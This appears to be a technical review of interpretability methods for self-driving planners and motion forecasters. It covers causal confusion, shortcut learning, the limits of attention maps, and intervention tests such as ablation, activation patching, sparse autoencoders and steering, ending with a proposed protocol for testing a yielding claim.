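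A faithful attention map of this network would reveal the fault by highlighting the light. But the example is a thought experiment, and its illustration is not an attention map from a trained network.

De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler tasks, two standard control problems and three Atari games. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the number on its screen had a lower prediction error than its counterpart but also scored lower in the game.

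The driving evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained planners on overhead images from the video game GTA V. A planner that also received the vehicle's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). But when it drove, it needed more interventions (2.94 compared with 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). The collision figures vary widely, by ±5.72 and ±2.55 respectively.

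De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion. The results match its symptoms, but a direct test would give the planner a false past path in an unchanged scene and check whether the plan follows that path. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later named this form of causal confusion the copycat problem, because the network learns to repeat its previous action.

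The driving comparison did not include an attention map, and one might not have helped. A planner that receives two successive camera frames can estimate its own speed from how far a parked car has shifted between them. A bright patch on the parked car could therefore mean that the planner is using it to predict whether the car will pull out, or to estimate the planner's own speed.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on new tests rather than on inspecting the network. They train one network that can work with any subset of its input features hidden. They then choose which features to hide by letting the different versions act, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree most. Recordings alone would not be enough to make this choice, because the version that copies the brake light performs so well on them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded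 Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also uses interventions, but only on the system's initial state.

Another approach is to train networks with records of where people look, as *GABRIL* (2025) does to reduce causal confusion. This could well shift a network's attention from the brake light to the pedestrian. It would help less with the presence planner, which already attends to the car a human driver would watch.

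### Ego speed in place of the cameras

In recorded driving, the ego vehicle's speed can play the same role as the brake light. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They used nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Their test was open-loop, meaning that the planner proposes a path for each recorded moment but never controls the vehicle. The main score is the distance between this path and the one the human drove.

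Ego-MLP is a small network trained on only the vehicle's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. The table compares it with full planners such as VAD, which also uses cameras, and includes runs of VAD with altered inputs. The values are averages over the first three seconds of the plan.

| Planner and input | Distance from the human's path | Collision rate | Rate of hitting the road edge |
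|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| VAD, speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones reduced its object-detection score to zero but moved its planned path only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. Ego-MLP, which uses no camera images, came slightly closer to the human driver's path than VAD did with normal images.

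The reaction to a false speed is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. A stationary vehicle should plan a much shorter path than a moving one, so a good planner's error would also rise. The result with blank images is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that VAD ignores its cameras, because blanking the images raised its collision rate by more than half.

Much of this is due to the dataset. In 73.9% of nuScenes, the vehicle drives straight on, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human driver did. A rule that holds the current speed and direction has an average error of only 0.83 metres. Li and colleagues introduced a metric that shows the weakness of this rule, the rate of hitting the road edge, which is 8.62% for the rule.

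They also built a planner in which a planning token attends to a bird's-eye-view grid computed from the images. In one version, they attached the speed and other ego data directly to the planning token. An attention map of this version would cover the grid but leave out the speed. It could also have bright areas even if the planner hardly needed the grid, because the attention weights must add up to 1.

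Li and colleagues plotted the strength of the grid's features instead of attention, and their plots did hint at a fault. The strongest features were mostly ahead of the vehicle when the planner had no ego data, but close around the vehicle and often behind it when ego data was added. The team suspects that the version with ego data had learned almost nothing useful from the images. Its average error of 0.35 metres, the same as Ego-MLP's, supports that.

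Later benchmarks reward the shortcut less. NAVSIM's combined score leaves out the distance from the human's path. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, so the planner drives in the CARLA simulator and must deal with the results of its own mistakes. It has five short routes for each of 44 kinds of scenario, so uneventful straight driving no longer dominates the average.

A low open-loop error is a poor guide to how well a planner drives in closed-loop tests. UniAD has an average error of 0.46 metres on nuScenes when its planner receives ego data. In a comparison by Gerstenecker and colleagues, it completed 1.42% of CARLA's long validation routes, while TF++, another sensor-based planner, completed 68.53%. The comparison did not blank the cameras or alter the ego speed, so UniAD may have failed for reasons other than its use of ego speed.

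### Shortcuts in PlanT 2.0

A planner can also follow the wrong rules and still do well in closed-loop tests. PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.02 for the expert it had learned from. On Longest6 v2, a set of medium-length routes, it scored slightly higher than the expert, 74.7 to 73. Gerstenecker and colleagues then changed individual scenes and found that the planner used several shortcuts.

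PlanT 2.0 steered around a construction site even when the site was in the opposite lane or beside the road on the right. But with the cones removed and the warning sign left in the lane, it didn't swerve at all. The cones apparently trigger a memorised manoeuvre. When the vehicle started closer to the site, the planner didn't make the lane change steeper, and its path ran into the obstacle.

A second shortcut involves a parked vehicle that pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. As the team moved the ego vehicle closer, PlanT 2.0 correctly planned lower and lower speeds, but below about 6 metres it planned to drive at 36 km/h, straight into the other vehicle. In the simulator, the parked vehicle pulls out at a time that depends on the ego vehicle's speed. If the planner brakes too early, the vehicle pulls out later than in any training example.

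PlanT 2.0's reaction to a crossing pedestrian depended on the speed limit. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 100 and 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They think the planner treats a high limit as a sign that the vehicle is moving fast and needs a longer distance to stop. They had left ego speed out of the inputs to avoid causal confusion, which made the planner depend on the speed limit, another misleading input.

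The ego vehicle's heading affects the planner much as the brake light does. The expert passes an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data a turned vehicle always coincides with a clear road. The team rotated the ego vehicle in four scenes with oncoming traffic. In all four, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the angle reached about 10 to 15 degrees.

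The team illustrated these faults with planned paths and speeds, not attention maps. Attention maps could have looked right for the parked vehicle, the pedestrian and the construction site, because the planner does have to respond to each of them. The heading would not have appeared in the maps, because PlanT 2.0 has no token for it and can only infer it from the angles of the route, the road map and other vehicles. Attention to an oncoming car could therefore contribute to the decision to drive towards it.

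Some of these results come from a single altered scene, and a vehicle turned by 30 degrees in front of oncoming traffic is unusual, so the results show that the shortcuts exist but not how often they cause accidents. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that the faults come from the scripted expert and the limited variety of scenes, and that camera-based planners trained on the same data probably share them.

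### Predictors that ignore neighbours or react to distant ones

Models that forecast how road users will move often have special components for interactions between them. *You Mostly Walk Alone* tested whether these components help by cutting the links between a road user and its neighbours. For the model Trajectron++, the average errors were as follows, and they are comparable only within a row:

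| Data | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Basketball players | 4.86 | 6.62 |

On the traffic and pedestrian data, real neighbours contributed almost nothing to accuracy, about as much as a random agent added from another time or scene. On the basketball data, real neighbours contributed clearly more than random ones. The model can therefore learn to use interactions, but the usual datasets provided little training signal for doing so.

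Another model in the study, PECNet, uses attention to combine information about neighbours. Removing all the neighbours changed its average error on a dataset of drone recordings from 9.29 to 9.28. The study includes no attention map for PECNet, but one could still have shown a high weight between two pedestrians, and a reader would have concluded that the model had noticed a possible collision.

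The forecasts may have changed even though the averages didn't, because improvements in some scenes can cancel out worse forecasts in others. Roelofs and colleagues found both when they deleted agents that human labellers considered irrelevant to a self-driving vehicle. The model MultiPath++ forecast the vehicle's own path better in 43.0% of cases. They therefore measured the size of the change in each scene, whether the forecast got better or worse.

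On average, the labellers marked only 13% of agents as relevant. Deleting all the relevant agents changed the error by 0.145 metres, hardly more than deleting all the irrelevant ones did. But when Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, the relevant ones changed the error almost three times as much. The models are more sensitive to relevant agents, but most scenes contain so many irrelevant ones that their small effects add up. In some scenes the error changed by more than a metre, and in one example the model no longer predicted the right turn that the vehicle went on to make.

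Two of the three model designs in this study use attention, but the main results do not include attention maps. A model may use a distant row of parked cars to work out where the road runs, as Roelofs and colleagues suggest, even though a map that highlighted those cars would look like a mistake. This inference is reasonable only while the cars stay parked. Randomly dropping stationary agents during training made one version of MultiPath++ less sensitive to their removal, reducing the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. It also reduced the ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres.

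More recent work is consistent with both findings, including the near balance of helpful and harmful neighbours in *Super Agents and Confounders*. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) presents a pedestrian model with two social features, one of which accounted for its largest share of the forecast in a basketball example. This fits the earlier result on basketball data, but it is only one example.

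### Mistaken beliefs about a real self-driving car

People who watch a car drive can also guess the wrong rule for its behavior when they see a plausible cause. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied this on a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their method, CW-Net, adds a layer that gives probabilities for named situations such as "close to cyclist". The planner bases its path on these probabilities, and a safety driver on a closed course could see them on a screen.

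In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle." When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the probability of "close to another vehicle" fell and the car set off. The screen's explanation was probably right, but moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the zone. The test used a variant of CW-Net that computed the named situations in parallel with the decision, so they did not determine it.

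In the second case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place with a similar speed profile. This test, the clearest of the three, shows that the cone was not needed for the stop, but not why the planner classified an empty road as a stopped vehicle.

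The third case is the most worrying because the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, as it should have. The probability of "close to cyclist" nevertheless stayed below 1%. Over several runs, the driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car each time.

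Kenny and colleagues did not show the driver attention maps. In the second case, a map with a bright patch on the cone could have strengthened the driver's mistaken belief, whether or not the cone affected the plan. In the third case, a planner without suitable features for cyclists could hardly attend to one usefully, so a map of its inputs might have given the same warning as CW-Net did.

The team then recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 people. One group received the CW-Net explanations and the other received generic ones, and both rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 with generic explanations, a large difference compared with the spread of the ratings.

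The study shows that explanations can lead people to drop a wrong belief, but not that people can recognise a correct explanation, since a false but convincing one might also have lowered the ratings. In tests on held-out data, only 23% of the situations that CW-Net reported in its explanations were present in the scene. Asking people to predict what the car will do in a new scene would measure their understanding better.

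### Whether maps still help to find faults

A defender of attention maps could reply that they don't need to reveal the planner's rule to be useful. An engineer notices attention in an odd place, suspects a fault and tests for it. Renz and colleagues noticed PlanT's occasional focus on a car close behind in this way. The reply works for some of the faults above, assuming that the map is faithful:

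| Fault | Would the map look odd? | Change that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Braking when the dashboard light is on | Yes | Cover the light |
| Using distant parked cars to forecast a turn | Yes | Delete the parked cars |
| Planning mostly from ego speed | Not necessarily, since the map leaves out the speed | Blank the cameras |
| Driving at oncoming traffic after turning out | Not necessarily, since the heading has no token | Rotate the ego vehicle |
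| Speeding up within 6 m of a vehicle pulling out | No, the vehicle is the right one | Move the ego vehicle closer |
| Swerving whenever there are cones | No, the site blocks the lane | Move the site or remove the cones |

Attention maps can help engineers notice when a planner relies on an object it should ignore, but not when it uses the right object in the wrong way. In that case, an engineer could see a sensible-looking map and stop looking for the fault. Unexpected highlights also produce many false leads, given that at most about half of the vehicles highlighted in PlanT 2.0 measurably affected its plan.

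Attention maps take little extra computation because the planner already computes the weights, whereas varying every property of every object in a scene takes many extra runs. An engineer could use the map to choose which object to vary first, then change its distance, speed and lane as well as deleting it. If the map had highlighted the parked vehicle in the pulling-out scene, this procedure would have found the sudden acceleration below 6 metres. It would have missed the fault with the heading, because rotating the ego vehicle does not change any object on the map.

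## Tests that intervene inside the planner

Changing a scene shows what a planner reacts to, but not which of its internal vectors produce the reaction. To find out, researchers edit the vectors while the planner is running. Ablation removes a feature, activation patching replaces a vector with one from another scene, and steering adds a chosen direction to a vector.

### Three edits and their controls

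Suppose a planner chooses a speed of 2 metres per second when a car is crossing the junction and 8 when the same car waits behind its line. An engineer has found an internal feature that seems to represent the crossing car. To ablate it, the engineer sets it to zero, or to its average over many scenes, and lets the remaining layers finish the plan. The average is often safer, because the feature may never be zero otherwise. If the speed rises from 2 to 8, yielding in this scene depended on the feature. Damage of any kind can change a plan, so the engineer also ablates other features that are about equally active, as a control.

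Activation patching needs two scenes that differ only in the property under test:

1. Run the planner on the donor scene, where the car is crossing, and save one internal vector.
2. Run it on the recipient scene, where the car is waiting.
3. Run the recipient scene again, but replace the same vector with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Calculate how much of the difference in speed the patch transfers:

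$$T = \frac{v_{\text{recipient}} - v_{\text{patched}}}{v_{\text{recipient}} - v_{\text{donor}}}$$

If the patched run gives 3.5 metres per second, *T* is (8 - 3.5)/(8 - 2), or 0.75. The vector then carries enough information to produce three quarters of the slowdown from 8 to 2 metres per second. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the yielding depends on that vector. As a control, the engineer copies the vector from a donor scene that differs in something irrelevant, such as the position of a parked car. Some models start from random noise, which can change the output by itself, so *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses the same noise in the original and patched runs of a robot model.

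A patch is informative only where other information can still reach the plan by another route. If a planner computes its plan entirely from one final vector, copying that vector always reproduces the donor's plan, whatever the vector represents.

Researchers often follow a probe with patching. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes this two-step method and cites a study of the chess network Leela Chess Zero. In that study, a probe could read the best move several turns ahead from the network, and patching showed that the network's output depended on this information in some positions.

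An engineer can steer the planner by adding a vector to its activations and gradually increasing the vector's size. The vector can be a probe's direction or the difference between the average activations in yielding and going scenes. If the plan changes as predicted, the later layers respond to that direction. As controls, the engineer can repeat the test with random vectors of the same length and with the direction for a rival explanation, such as low speed.

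### Sparse autoencoders

To ablate or steer a feature, an engineer has to find one first. The single numbers in an embedding are poor candidates, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. The encoder computes an activation for every direction, keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results:

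$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Here *x* is the embedding, *z* holds the activations, and *x̂* is the rebuilt embedding. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while the planner's own parameters stay fixed. Researchers call the directions *features*. Since only a few are active in each scene, a person can look at the scenes that activate a feature and guess what it stands for.

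A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an embedding exactly, and even small errors can lower the planner's score. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted one into GTRS, a planner that scores candidate trajectories. The autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the embeddings, yet the planner's score on an extended version of the NAVSIM benchmark fell from 0.524 to 0.496. To isolate the effect of an edit, researchers should therefore compare the edited run with a run through the unedited autoencoder.

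### Route intent in the Purdue planner

Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University trained sparse autoencoders on their single-camera planner. Its planning token starts from the route command and the last four seconds of the vehicle's motion, then collects information from the image in four transformer blocks. The team trained one autoencoder per block and focused on the last autoencoder, which has 384 features, at most 24 of them active in any scene.

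The team grouped the features without using labels. They kept the 258 features that were active in 0.5% to 50% of the validation scenes, and linked any two whose on-off patterns correlated at 0.35 or higher. This produced four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. With a cutoff of 0.20, almost all the features merged into one group. With a cutoff of 0.40, there were six groups, but the four main ones remained. A clustering method without a cutoff put 94.3% of the features in the same groups.

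The scenes that activated each group most strongly showed slow straight driving, fast straight driving, slow left turns and slow right turns. The team assigned every validation scene to its most active group and labeled each group with a route command by majority vote. The group's label matched the scene's command in 98.3% of scenes (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right).

The route command is one of the planner's inputs, where anyone could read it with 100% accuracy, so the 98.3% accuracy doesn't show that the planner recognises turns. It means that the command is still easy to read after four blocks and that the autoencoder preserved it. Most scenes also have a "straight" command. The four percentages together imply a share of between 78 and 89%, so always answering "straight" would be that accurate. Almost one right-turn scene in seven went to the wrong group.

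The study does show that the features contain more than a copy of the command. The team ran 9,000 images with every combination of three commands and two motion histories, one for a stopped vehicle and one for steady driving at about 6 metres per second. The command, the motion history and their interaction together explained 67% of the variation in the features. The image alone explained 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. These shares depend on the chosen inputs, which included commands that the road in an image might not allow.

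### Steering and score correction in the same planner

In the steering test, Gagvani and colleagues raised one feature at a time, usually by up to two standard deviations of its activation. They rebuilt the planning token from the edited features and let the planner compute and score new trajectories. They tested each feature on the 64 scenes in which it was naturally most active. The table shows the strongest feature for three properties of the plan.

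| Property of the plan | Feature | Average change at the largest dose, in standard deviations | Scenes with a consistent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | 0.715 | 100% |
| Final sideways position | 326 | 0.431 | 95% |
| Curvature | 118 | 0.472 | 64% |

So the planner's later stages respond to these features, most reliably for braking and sideways position. But the team picked the best of 340 active features using the same scenes that supplied the scores, which probably makes the effects look larger than they would be in new scenes. The test also lacks random directions as a control. Showing that the planner needs feature 137 to brake would require an ablation, because this test only raises features.

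Feature 137 controls braking, but its group's name doesn't indicate this because the group's top scenes show fast straight driving. More generally, a feature's ordinary behaviour poorly predicted the effect of raising it. The team checked whether features that normally accompany harder braking also increase braking when raised. The directions agreed for 56.7% of features, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They agreed for 59.7% of features for sideways position and only 40.3% for curvature.

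Tests with edited photographs gave similar results. The team used an image generator to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and kept the other inputs fixed. In one scene, a red light changed the plan from driving on to stopping. Features that reacted to such edits had the matching effect on braking in 61% of cases, and the correlation between response and effect was 0.17. That is too weak to predict a feature's effect from what it responds to, although the team interprets the results as consistent alignment between the two.

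In the last experiment, the team used the sparse features to improve the planner. The planner generates 50 candidate trajectories and often fails to select the best one, so the team trained an adapter, a small additional network that corrects the candidates' scores. With the sparse features as input, the adapter reduced the average distance between the selected trajectory and the human's path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres out of 1.40 metres. The selected trajectory's average rank improved from 16.7 to 15.6. The reduction in distance was 2.74% for an adapter that received the raw planning token, and 2.86% for one with a randomly initialised encoder of the same size, trained together with the adapter.

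The sparse features therefore contribute at most about 1 centimetre of the 5. The paper gives one result per adapter, so it is unclear whether this difference would persist after retraining. All the tests are open-loop, so they don't show how an edited planner would drive, as the team acknowledges.

### Faults and a correction in *Driving the Wrong Way*

Motzkus and Bernhard used sparse autoencoders to look for faults in two planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS gives each candidate trajectory separate scores for criteria such as collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. They placed an autoencoder with 256 features just before the scoring stage. To name the features, they grouped those with similar activity and looked at the scenes that activated them most. They also traced some features back to regions of the camera image. Finally, they replaced individual features with their average values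 and measured how much each score changed.

One group of features was most active when there was a car ahead, and it affected all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the planner has learned a correlation between having a close car in front and being at a junction or traffic light. When they chose trajectories that would hit the car ahead, the same features had much more influence on the collision scores, as they should.

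The traffic-light finding is plausible, but the method could exaggerate it. It scales each feature's effect against the largest effect on the same score, so every score appears to have at least one strong link, even if no feature changes it much. It also uses absolute values, which don't show whether a car ahead raises or lowers the traffic-light score. Reporting the size and direction of the change in scenes with a car but no junction would make the case stronger.

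iPad has a simpler fault, in that the planner apparently doesn't use the rear camera. Removing that camera's image didn't change any feature activations, and the paper found no measurable gradient from the prediction to the camera.

For the correction, Motzkus and Bernhard set three GTRS features to zero. One had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. They tested the result with the benchmark's own scoring, not the planner's predicted scores:

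| Measure | Autoencoder unchanged | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The edited planner also beat the original planner, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524. The gain is large for such a simple edit, but the vehicle made less progress, so more cautious driving might account for much of the gain. A useful comparison would be to select slower trajectories in the original planner, with the same loss of progress.

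The paper reports no test that removes three randomly chosen features. This control matters because some disturbances evidently help this planner by accident. Another autoencoder in the same study, with 1,024 features, raised the score to 0.552 with no features removed. The experiment also does not correct the traffic-light fault, since the score for obeying lights was almost perfect from the start and barely changed.

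### Control vectors in motion forecasters

Steering works more precisely in some models that forecast the movements of road users. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) tested transformer forecasters, which process similar information to planners but do not plan. To make a control vector for speed, Taş and Wagner paired internal states from low-speed and high-speed examples, subtracted one from the other, and used PCA to find the main direction of the differences. They also made vectors for acceleration, turning direction and type of road user, from pedestrian to vehicle.

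Adding different amounts of the speed vector changed the forecast speed almost in proportion. For changes of up to 50% in either direction, the correlation between the amount added and the change in speed was 0.988, and using a sparse autoencoder raised it to 0.993. A version of the model trained on another dataset responded less regularly, with a correlation of 0.877. A probe was also less accurate at reading speed from that version, at 75% compared with 95%.

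Taş and Wagner then created test data in which vehicles drove at about half their recorded future speed. Without the steering vector, the best of the model's forecasts missed the altered path by 3.27 metres on average. Applying the vector at a strength chosen to halve the speed reduced this error to 1.17 metres, while a weaker setting gave 1.69 metres and a stronger one 1.81. The vector can therefore correct forecasts for a change in speed when the size of the change is known, as it was in this test.

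The speed vector and the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector are only 10.9 degrees apart, so steering towards "vehicle" is almost the same edit as steering towards "fast". Taş and Wagner expected this, since vehicles move faster than pedestrians. A planner's "yield" vector could likewise be a "slow" vector, which would be easy to check by measuring the angle between the two.

The vectors also act on states that represent past motion, so adding the speed vector may only make the vehicle's past look faster, as a false speed reading would. The experiment shows that the forecast depends on information about past motion, but it doesn't show where the model computes future speed.

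### Editing the prediction for one vehicle

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, ran a test much closer to the crossing-car claim. They studied two driving policies and a trajectory forecaster. They trained probes to read where a neighbouring vehicle would be one to four seconds later, then added the probe's direction for a chosen position to only that vehicle's vector. In most cases the new position put the neighbour in the ego vehicle's way, and in the rest it replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

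The plan for the ego vehicle changed in 36 of 59 cases for a policy trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for a policy trained by trial and error in simulation, and 40 of 64 for the forecaster. This is good evidence that information about a neighbour's future can reach the ego plan. But Jeon and colleagues read the plan from a later layer with another probe, which divides the surroundings into only 64 cells, and they didn't measure whether the vehicle drove differently. Comparing these rates with those for random vectors of the same length would show how many of the changes were due to the predicted position rather than the disturbance alone.

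### Edits outside the network's normal range

A steered vector may be unlike any the network produces on its own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors in two language models with the natural changes between tasks. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. At the natural length, they had little effect. A successful edit can therefore push a network towards an answer without recreating the state in which it normally gives that answer.

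The Purdue steering test could have a milder form of this problem. In the scene where a feature is most active, any increase raises it above its highest value in the validation set. The edit also leaves the other features unchanged, although features in the same group usually rise together.

An edit of natural length can still have an unnatural direction. Suppose a planner can pass a parked van on the left or the right and represents each option with a different internal vector. Moving in a straight line from one vector to the other passes through a midpoint that may represent neither option, and the resulting plan could run into the van. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with steering along the curved surface on which the network's own activations lie. A simpler precaution is to report the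 distance from each edited vector to its nearest natural vector, compared with the usual distance between neighbouring natural vectors.

### Dormant pathways

An edit of normal size can also work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patches that copy only the part of a vector along one direction. Their small example translates easily into driving. Suppose three internal numbers determine how hard a vehicle brakes:

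$$\text{braking} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

In every real scene, *h*₁ and *h*₃ both equal the danger from a crossing car, and *h*₂ is 0. A mild scene has the state (1, 0, 1) and braking of 1, while a severe scene has the state (5, 0, 5) and braking of 5.

An engineer patches the severe scene's value into the mild scene along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. This splits the difference of 4 in *h*₁ equally, adding 2 to each number, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1). Braking is 2 × 2 + 1, or 5, the same as in the severe scene. The patch looks like a complete success, although *h*₁ has no effect on braking, *h*₂ is never active in real driving, and *h*₃, which normally causes the braking, hasn't changed.

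Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report examples in the language model GPT-2. Their test removes the part of the direction that the next layer ignores, then checks whether the patch still works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and show that even the correct direction can fail the test. In the small example, patching along *h*₃ gives the right answer of 5, but patching after the removal gives only 1.8.

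That figure holds only if the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. If the engineer restores it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the answer is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The example shows that dormant pathways are possible, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to detect them.

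Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. GPT-2 solves one task 91.6% of the time, but the disputed patches produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their objection weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but researchers still need to check what a direction does in unedited scenes.

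Copying the whole vector avoids the mixed state in the example, because the network really produces the state (5, 0, 5). This makes whole-vector patches safer evidence about normal operation, though they can't identify which part of the vector matters. Makelov and colleagues also describe a successful one-direction patch, which they confirmed with separate evidence about how the network solves the task.

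### Backup pathways

An ablation can miss a real cause if another part of the network compensates for the part removed. McGrath and colleagues found such backup behaviour in language models in 2023, according to Makelov and colleagues. In a planner, one attention head might lower the planned speed by 6 metres per second for a crossing car, while a second head does the same only when the first is inactive. Ablating the first head would leave the plan unchanged, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that it had no role.

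Ablating both heads together would reveal the effect, and so would ablating the first while holding the second at its value from the original run, which keeps the backup from starting. The problem is similar to that of the two stopped cars that mask each other's influence in removal tests, except that the backup head is inactive until the first head is ablated.

### Concept names chosen from top examples

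A feature's name can be wrong even if the edit works as intended. Researchers usually name features from the few scenes that activate them most strongly. Gagvani and colleagues characterised each group from 50 of 106,360 validation scenes, less than 0.05%. Makelov and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which the top examples for single neurons suggested conflicting meanings, depending on the dataset.

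If many of the scenes that most strongly activate the "car ahead" features in GTRS show queues at red lights, the features may stand for the queue or the light as well as the car. It would then be reasonable for them to influence the traffic-light score. To check the name, a researcher could use it to predict the features' activations in new scenes that have a car ahead, a traffic light, both or neither. Someone who doesn't know the activations should sort the scenes into these four groups, and the set should include scenes that activate the features weakly or moderately.

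### A protocol for the crossing car

Suppose a team wants to test the claim "this planner yields because of the crossing car". The planner has one token per road user, and the team can control the other vehicles in a simulator. The junction has no signs or lights, and another car is leaving the junction ahead of the ego vehicle.

Before the test, the team writes down its prediction. Yielding means that the planned speed is at least 3 metres per second lower than when the same car waits behind its line. The team averages each plan over many orders of the input objects, so that ordering noise stays well below this threshold. It expects these results:

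| Run | Expected speed if the claim holds | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Car crossing | 2 m/s | None, since this run only sets the baseline |
| Crossing car deleted | About 8 m/s | Speed stays near 2 m/s |
| Same car waiting behind its line | About 8 m/s | Speed stays near 2 m/s |
| Car waiting, but with its vector copied from the crossing run | Well below 8 m/s | Speed stays near 8 m/s |
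| Car waiting, with an equally large random change to its vector | About 8 m/s | Speed falls as much as with the copied vector |
| Car waiting, with the leaving car's vector changed by the same amount | About 8 m/s | Speed falls as much as with the copied vector |

Deleting the car or making it wait tests whether the car affects the planner's decision. Copying the vector tests whether that effect passes through the car's own token inside the planner. At the entrance to the first layer, copying the vector is equivalent to making the car cross, so *T* should be 1, and any other value points to a mistake in the code. In later layers, *T* may fall because other tokens already carry information about the car. The team chooses a layer using 20 practice junctions and then keeps it fixed.

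In the dose-response test, the team varies the crossing car's arrival time. If the ego vehicle needs three seconds to reach the junction, the planned speed should be lowest when the car also arrives after about three seconds, and should return to 8 metres per second when the car arrives after eight seconds. The response needn't be linear, since a good planner may switch suddenly from going to yielding. The team can also blend the crossing and waiting vectors in steps of 25%, but this is weaker evidence because a blended vector may not correspond to any real car.

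The team then repeats the test at 100 new junctions, varying the ego vehicle's speed, the car's direction of approach and the number of other vehicles so that low speed can't serve as a proxy for yielding. It considers the claim about the car's token supported if *T* is at least 0.5 at 80 or more junctions and each control reaches 0.5 at no more than 10. It publishes the result for every junction, including those where the planner didn't originally yield.

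If only the test with copied vectors fails, the crossing car may still cause the yielding, but the team hasn't found where the planner represents that information. If the planner yields just as much to the waiting car, it is reacting to the presence of a car at the junction, not to the car's movement across it. The whole claim is refuted if, at most junctions, the planned speed stays near 2 metres per second after the team deletes the crossing car, and deleting it together with other vehicles has no more effect than deleting those vehicles alone.
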